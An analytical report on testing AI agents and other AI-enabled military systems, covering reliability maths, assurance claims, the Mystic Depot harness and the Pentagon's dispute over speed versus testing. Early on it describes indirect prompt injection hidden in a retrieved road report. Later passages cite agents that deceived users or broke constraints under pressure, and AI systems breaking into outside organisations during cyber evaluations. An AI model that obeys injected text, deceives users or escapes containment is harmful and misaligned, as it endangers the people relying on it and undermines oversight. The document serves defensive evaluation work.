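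Agents choose their information too, which complicates designed experiments. If the route-planning agent uses drone video in clear air and written reports in dust, comparing clear and dusty runs mixes the effect of the weather with that of the source. An opponent can also attack through these sources by indirect prompt injection, hiding an instruction in text that the agent retrieves, such as a road report. The model then follows the instruction as if it came from headquarters. Checking the report's format would not detect the attack.

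### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks need very reliable steps. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

| Reliability of each step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The agent must be 99.74 per cent reliable at each step to complete 95 per cent of its 20-step tasks. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this with 80 per cent confidence takes 628 steps without an error, or about 32 whole tasks. The drone also needed 32 patrols, so testing the steps separately does not reduce the amount of testing, even if errors are independent.

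Steps are rarely independent, because each uses the results of earlier ones and all the steps in a task share the same conditions. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy, with 99.9 per cent reliability per step, and the tenth is hard, perhaps because reports are missing or contradictory, with 90.9 per cent. The average over all steps is still 99 per cent, but the agent completes 90 per cent of tasks instead of 82, because its failures cluster in the hard tasks, as the convoy's missed mines did in dusty missions. It completes only 15 per cent of the hard tasks.

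Dependence between steps can also lower the overall completion rate. An agent's record of its own work grows with every step, and the agent may make more mistakes as the record gets longer. If each of the first ten steps is 99 per cent reliable and each of the next ten is 97 per cent reliable, the agent completes 67 per cent of twenty-step tasks. Testers who ran only ten-step tasks would have predicted 82 per cent.

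Clustering also makes results look more certain than they are. Fifty runs of 20 steps produce 1,000 recorded steps, but if the correlation between steps in the same run is 0.1, they contain about as much information as 345 independent ones.

These calculations assume that one error ruins the task, whereas an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors that the agent corrects before they do harm, and n is the number of steps, then:

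chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent makes an error in 1 per cent of steps and 80 per cent of those errors are corrected, it completes 96 per cent of 20-step tasks. But checking can also introduce errors. If it turns 0.5 per cent of correct results into wrong ones, the success rate falls to 87 per cent.

Testers should measure the correction rate in complete runs. A model that misread a mine report may misread it again when it checks its work, and a correction comes too late if trucks have already driven onto the mined road. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more authoritative each time one agent passes it to another.

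### Which claims current tests can support

Richard and colleagues examined 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They extracted 240 test practices and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. This gave them eight assumptions in four groups:

- **Specifiability:** testers can define in advance the system's behaviour, its inputs, and the tools and platforms it connects to.
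- **Stability:** repeated trials are comparable, evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed.
- **Composability:** tests of the parts are a guide to the whole.
- **Supervisability:** an operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene.

Agents weaken all eight, according to the paper. This damages an assurance case's argument, which connects the evidence to the claim. A programme can state a clear claim and collect sound test results, yet lack a good reason to expect the system to behave the same way in the field.

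The paper concludes that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "the agent plans convoys safely", but that programmes may be able to support narrower claims as methods mature. It derives ten such claims, which the table applies to the route-planning agent.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one defined role and setting | Scenarios sampled from declared roads, weather and threats | An opponent can create conditions outside the declaration |
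| Testers can recognise a bad process behind a plausible plan | Review of each tool call and the order of steps | Labelling every step is slow |
| Software checks critical actions before they happen | Attempts to make the agent break each rule | Someone has to express the rule precisely |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting state | A stable average can hide unstable tasks |
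| Testers can find the cause of a change | Replays with one item in memory altered | A replay contains only what the software recorded |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on them | Withdrawal of a false mine report, then a check of every plan that used it | Copies may survive in other agents' memories |
| The assembled system performs as tests of its parts suggest, within known limits | Tests of the whole with different structures | The number of combinations grows quickly |
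| Testers can observe what agents pass to each other | Deliberately distorted messages | Free text has no fixed specification |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Known faults planted at handovers | A false but well-formed message may pass every check |
| Testers can detect emergent abilities or goals | Monitoring during integration and use | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

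The claims about combined agents are among the hardest to support. One agent might plan a convoy's fuel for a noon departure while another plans its escort for dawn. Each plan passes its own test, and the fault appears only when someone combines them. Attackers can also exploit combinations. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that the paper cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. The experiment involved deliberate misuse rather than a military planning system, but it shows why separate safety tests are not enough.

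### Limits that software can enforce

Engineers can enforce some limits while the agent runs. They write each limit as a rule in a precise language, and a separate program checks each action before the model's output becomes a command to a tool, blocking any action that breaks a rule. For the route-planning agent, one rule could allow it to read the mine database but not change it, and another could stop it from sending a movement order without an officer's approval. In one proposed design, engineers formally verify the whole set of rules before deployment, so the program only has to check each action against them during the mission.

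This works for actions that someone can define. A rule can stop the agent from reassigning any unit with a task in the next two hours, which would have protected the main attack. A rule such as "Choose a safe route" is too vague to enforce. The approval rule would not stop an officer from approving a route across wet clay.

Richard and colleagues describe contracts that require compliance with a stated probability, for cases where a rule cannot guarantee it on every run. Testers can check such a contract with the zero-failure rule, but the runs have to include serious attempts to provoke a violation.

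### When a claim expires and who owns the doubt

Test evidence for ordinary equipment usually remains valid until someone changes the design, but an agent with memory can change without any declared update. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which it does not distinguish from observations. The agent's behaviour then depends on information it did not have when it was tested, but nothing prompts a new test because the software version has not changed.

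Richard and colleagues want each claim to have conditions under which it expires. These could include a new agent in the team or a measured change in behaviour. To detect a change in behaviour, a unit can keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and periodically compare its outputs with the fielded agent's on a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives. Some disagreement is normal. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 12 per cent of 200 requests, random variation would rarely push disagreement with the fielded agent above about 17 per cent, so a higher figure is a reason to retest. The baseline should stay fixed, because an alarm that adjusts to recent behaviour can miss a slow decline.

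Some uncertainty will remain, and the paper calls for a named party to be responsible for it. Testers describe what the agent does and how sure they are, and the authority that fields it decides whether that is acceptable. When a claim expires, the authority has to renew its decision to field the agent or withdraw the agent. The paper does not specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test. It also does not assess how to show that human supervision works, although automation bias makes an operator's presence weak evidence of control.

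The paper acknowledges further limits. The strain on established methods is "primarily inferred" from the properties of agents and descriptions of the methods, and no empirical testing has confirmed it. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints and remain untested in command and control. Classified programmes may already have better answers.

Armies use exercises to assess human staffs, who also choose their own sources, produce different plans and remember earlier missions. Exercises would help with agents too, but unlike officers, agents can all share one model and change overnight when a vendor releases an update. The paper's reasoning justifies expiry conditions and run-time limits, but it doesn't show how often a particular agent will fail.

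### Mystic Depot

The Pentagon has asked industry for a tool that could supply some of these figures. On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which seeks commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a request called Mystic Depot. Companies had until 24 March to respond. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the request covers benchmarks and an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to any AI system, gives it tasks, and scores and reports the results. The harness must work on unclassified, classified and isolated networks, and continue to monitor models after the first test.

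Three of its functions bear directly on operational degradation:

- **Stress:** the harness should simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment". For the route-planning agent, this could mean cutting the link to the mine database at the same point in every run.
- **Human-AI comparison:** experts should be able to compare workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and both together.
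- **Red-teaming:** the harness should automatically run hostile prompts and known patterns of attack.

ExecutiveGov reports that the benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models to establish fair baselines. The journalist Peck adds that the harness must not give any vendor or architecture a systematic advantage.

Comparing human-AI teams with people alone and the AI alone is valuable because a team can do worse than the AI alone, but it requires many scenarios. If people alone succeed in 75 per cent of scenarios and teams in 85 per cent, testers need about 250 independent scenarios for each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

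Although a common government harness is neutral, a model's score from it may not apply to the same model inside a contractor's agent, with different tools and memory. Richard and colleagues cite findings that the software framework around a model can affect performance about as much as the choice of model. Testers have to connect the harness to the complete agent as the unit will use it.

Testers also have to contain the system they are testing. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own cybersecurity evaluations, in which AI systems had broken into real outside organisations. A harness that runs automated attacks on agents with working tools needs strong isolation and a way to stop any run.

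No contract award or finished harness for Mystic Depot appears to have been announced by early October 2026, so it shows what the Pentagon wants to measure but has produced no public results. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* had urged a similar move from vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations to continuous tests run by the department.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a separate civilian programme in July 2026. It will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), which should make it harder to train a model on the answers. But its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026), so its scores will be of little use for judging how well a model plans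 a convoy.

### Missing data, long tasks and lost tools

Richard and colleagues review research on how language-model agents degrade, mostly in civilian tasks. In long tasks, small mistakes accumulate and agents often lose track of causes and goals. An agent's memory can hold both old and updated information without the agent determining which is valid. Under pressure to achieve a result, many leading models broke constraints or deceived their users, and newer generations were not reliably safer.

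Random variation also makes claimed improvements hard to trust. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. The review gives no failure rate for any named current model working with noisy inputs or without one of its tools, so a commander cannot use it to estimate how an agent would perform when the network fails.

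A programme could measure this for its own agent by injecting one fault at a time. It should count silent failures separately from cases where the agent reports a problem. The results below are invented and show 100 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Sound plan | Agent reports a gap and stops | Unsound plan without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 88 | 4 | 8 |
| Weather feed unavailable | 40 | 45 | 15 |
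| Weather feed six hours old | 52 | 6 | 42 |

Old data are more dangerous for the convoy than a lost feed, because the agent produces an unsound plan without warning in 42 runs instead of 15. A tester who counted only sound plans would conclude the opposite. Engineers could reduce the danger from old data without changing the model, by having ordinary software check the time stamp and disconnect an outdated feed.

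## Testing before fielding or during use: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

All these tests take time, and units have to do without a system while testers examine it. Since 2025 the Pentagon's leaders have argued that the armed forces should field AI sooner and find more of its faults in use. Critics in Congress and at watchdog groups want independent testers to look for the faults first.

### The case for speed

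Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the general argument in a speech at the National War College in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times (2026). By this reasoning, a programme that moves quickly is more likely to buy a system that works badly, but troops spend less time in danger waiting for it.

Suppose mines destroy ten supply trucks a month, and a new search vehicle would save four of them. If the vehicle works, testing it for six months before fielding means losing 24 trucks it would have saved, and perhaps the lives of their crews. These losses would not appear in any test report, because they happen to units still waiting for the vehicle.

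Operational use also reveals faults that tests miss. If a fault appears on average once in 500 patrols, a 32-patrol test has about a 6 per cent chance of triggering it, while a fleet that flies 1,000 patrols has an 86 per cent chance. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January depends on learning from use. In it, Hegseth calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days and updates that arrive faster than an opponent can adapt.

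Models can also lose accuracy with age, as Vela and colleagues found, so a long test uses up part of a model's useful life. Hegseth is concerned instead that commercial models improve so fast that a force using last year's version falls behind. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend). The published strategy contains no estimate of either risk.

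The Senate Appropriations Committee shares the Pentagon's impatience with slow purchasing, and criticises the "lagging pace of acquisitions" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. In its 2025 review of weapons testing, GAO favoured involving testers early, which can save time because engineers learn of faults while they are still cheap to fix. By August 2026 the Pentagon had acted on none of the review's 13 recommendations, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

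### What the January strategy changes

Hegseth lists test, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding. The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

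The exception for statutes protects some testing requirements but not others. Congress requires DOT&E to report on a major weapon before full-rate production, so the board cannot waive that report. The department's own manuals require the independent test dataset and the mission-based risk assessment, so the board apparently could waive them. The strategy does not specify which requirements the board should waive.

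The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board, oversees the developmental testers and CDAO, and receives monthly progress reports on the main AI projects. This resembles the conflict of interest that reformers criticised in 1983.

The strategy also directs CDAO to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. That may be enough time for some tests but not others. For the route-planning agent, ten conditions with 32 tasks each make 320 tasks, which the agent could finish in 53 hours at ten minutes a task. If an officer needs half an hour to grade each plan, grading takes 160 hours, or one working week for four officers. A trial with operators and convoys would be much harder to fit into 30 days, and the programme would have to start again with the next release.

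### The case for testing first

Programmes have reason to overlook faults in their own products, as the early history of the Sergeant York gun illustrates. The strategy may strengthen that incentive. It sets "aggressive timelines" for seven leading projects and requires CDAO to rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. A project leader who stops for three weeks to find out why a model misses mines could fall in the ranking behind one who carries on.

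Independent testers also have an incentive to ask for one more trial, because people may blame them for approving a bad weapon but seldom for delaying a good one. DOT&E has no veto, which already limits this problem.

Testing also gives commanders information they need to use a system well. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that human control of military AI depends on understanding a system's operating boundaries through development, testing and training. If the military fields the reconnaissance drone without testing it in dust, the drone's first commander has to learn its limits in those conditions during a mission.

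Learning in use has two further weaknesses. First, some failures cannot be undone. What the US Navy learned after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner could not help the people on board. Second, a unit can learn from a fault only if someone notices it. A drone that gives no sign when it misses trucks in dust may fly 1,000 patrols without anyone learning of the problem.

### The cuts at DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reorganise immediately. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO reported on the effects on 30 June 2026.

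GAO's staff figures differ from those in other reports because GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which the order cut from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The other reports gave the number of people, including military staff. The planned total comes from Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*.

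| What the figure counts | Before the order | Under the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | – | – |
| Civilian and military staff together | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 46 (30 civilian, 15 military, one senior leader) | – |

The cut was therefore 76 per cent of authorised civilian posts but about half of all staff. Warren's letter gives 74 per cent, which matches neither figure. One source also counts 106 civilians and another 82, possibly because some left between the two counts.

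DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing, merged or ended. DOT&E removed others because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

Even with the shorter list, there are more programmes for each authorised civilian post than before the order. There were 2.1 per post before the order, 5.8 immediately after the cut and 3.8 with the 45 posts of January 2026. These averages understate the workload of the people who assess weapons, because some of the posts are administrative.

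Those assessors told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, where AI-enabled systems have already reached flight tests. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. However, GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

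The office oversees few programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. The assessors worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. An AI-enabled system that a service wants quickly is a natural candidate for it.

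GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. It did not identify a fielded weapon that had failed because of the cuts, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless. GAO finished its audit only 13 months after the order, and a smaller office is less likely to document a shortfall.

### Ten AI projects

GAO's second report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers AI more directly. It examines how the department applies its principles for responsible AI, which include monitoring systems in use. GAO asked ten military organisations about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

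EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the full split of the answers.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

A "yes" to the question about risks may be a good sign, because an office can mitigate only the risks it has found. The four offices that had identified none may have harmless projects or may not have looked hard enough. "Did not know" is different from "no", and some of the projects were at an early stage, as GAO's Alissa Czyz explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But an office that plans to learn from use should decide on monitoring before it fields a system, because it needs a baseline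 and a way to collect labels.

The survey cannot show how common these answers are across the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even in a random sample of ten, three answers of "did not know" would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so the answers cannot be used to measure the strategy's effects. Neither GAO's report on the survey nor the June report identifies a failure in the field caused by the cuts at DOT&E.

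Some answers described practical obstacles to testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force complained that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. Testers with these problems could not check whether a model's training data included wet clay.

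The CDAO division that is meant to help with such problems had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they faced during the gap. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

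### The withdrawal of the annual reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website to a restricted network. The department explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). People with a military access card can still read the reports.

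The department's concern is plausible. One report might mention that a radar takes ten minutes to restart, and another that a certain ship has no other radar. Neither fact alone is much use to an opponent, but software could search thousands of pages for such pairs. The concern applies more to future reports than to old ones, which an opponent has had years to download.

Critics reply that the law leaves the department little choice. In their letter of 12 August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite the DOT&E statute, which requires an unclassified version with no distribution restrictions whenever the director submits a restricted report to Congress. Greg Williams of the watchdog group POGO also reads a 2011 law as requiring the department to post such reports online. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials briefly removed the reports from the website but still gave printed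 copies to news organisations.

The withdrawal also makes the argument over speed harder for people outside the government to settle. The annual reports were one of the public's two main sources of unclassified information on major weapons programmes, along with a yearly GAO assessment. Without the DOT&E reports, outsiders cannot easily compare how many shortfalls testers documented before and after the office lost staff.

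### What Congress has done

Congress has defended DOT&E's budget in law but has not restored its staff. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to fulfil its duties, including money for outside analysts. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not meeting this requirement. In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times.

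The authorisation bill for 2027 was unfinished in September. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July. As of 18 September, POGO (2026) expected the two chambers to start negotiating, possibly from the Senate committee's text. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House version as more favourable to industry and the Senate version as more rigid, with many reporting requirements.

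The House bill has provisions that support each side of the dispute. A proposed framework would speed up the approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The bill would also create a programme to track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This programme could supply the field data needed to learn during use, but not data on degradation that no unit notices.

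Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in a letter of 21 September that recent events had increased their concern that agencies had put AI adoption ahead of effective governance. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, raised a separate problem in May 2025 when he said that the department often suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Someone still has to accept the residual risk of a system fielded early, and a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board removes a requirement without reducing that risk.

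### How quickly someone would notice

The search vehicle can illustrate what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault. If it does, drivers who trust it take more risks, and mines destroy ten extra trucks a month until someone notices the fault and withdraws the vehicle. A six-month test would certainly find the fault.

If the unit fields the vehicle at once, it has a 70 per cent chance of saving 24 trucks during those six months, an expected gain of 16.8. Against this, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing ten extra trucks for each month that the fault goes unnoticed:

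expected gain from fielding early = 0.7 × 24 − 0.3 × 10 × months until withdrawal

| Months until someone withdraws a faulty vehicle | Expected trucks gained by fielding early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 6 | −1.2 |
| 12 | −19.2 |

Fielding early is better if the unit would withdraw a faulty vehicle within about five and a half months, and worse if it would take longer. A programme can therefore strengthen the case for fielding early by paying for monitors, checked answers and unannounced trials. It can also keep testing after fielding, so that testers find the fault by the sixth month even if the unit does not.

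The case for testing first also depends on how likely the test is to find the fault. If the chance were only 50%, testing first would prevent only half of the expected losses, and fielding early would be better for up to about 11 months. Advocates of testing first therefore need tests that would find the faults that matter, and a long trial in clear air would do little to support their case.

The calculation counts every loss in trucks, which hides the most difficult disagreement. Withdrawing a system quickly limits losses that build up over months, but it cannot prevent a loss that a single error causes all at once. How much a programme can safely learn from a system in use therefore depends on what the AI does.

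| Use | A serious error | Can someone correct it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafts a convoy order | The route crosses wet clay | Yes, if an officer notices before the trucks leave |
| A drone watches a road | It misses an approaching convoy | Sometimes, if another sensor finds the convoy |
| A vehicle searches for mines | It misses a mine | Rarely, once the trucks are moving |
| A model identifies targets for a missile | It labels an airliner as hostile | No, once the missile hits |

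The January strategy does not draw this distinction. Its seven leading projects include a service that gives commercial models to three million staff, and agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth expects the same speed from all of them. Advocates of speed and advocates of testing could agree to test the missile earlier and release the agent that drafts orders quickly, without abandoning their main arguments.

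They would still have to agree on which field data count. The strategy calls for measures of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Decisions about which systems to fund or drop are based mainly on usage and the effect on missions. The strategy does not specifically call for error rates. Usage can stay high while a model gets worse, for example if an operator relies on the drone as much in dust as in clear air. The effect on missions is a better measure, but only if someone also records the trucks and mines that the system missed.
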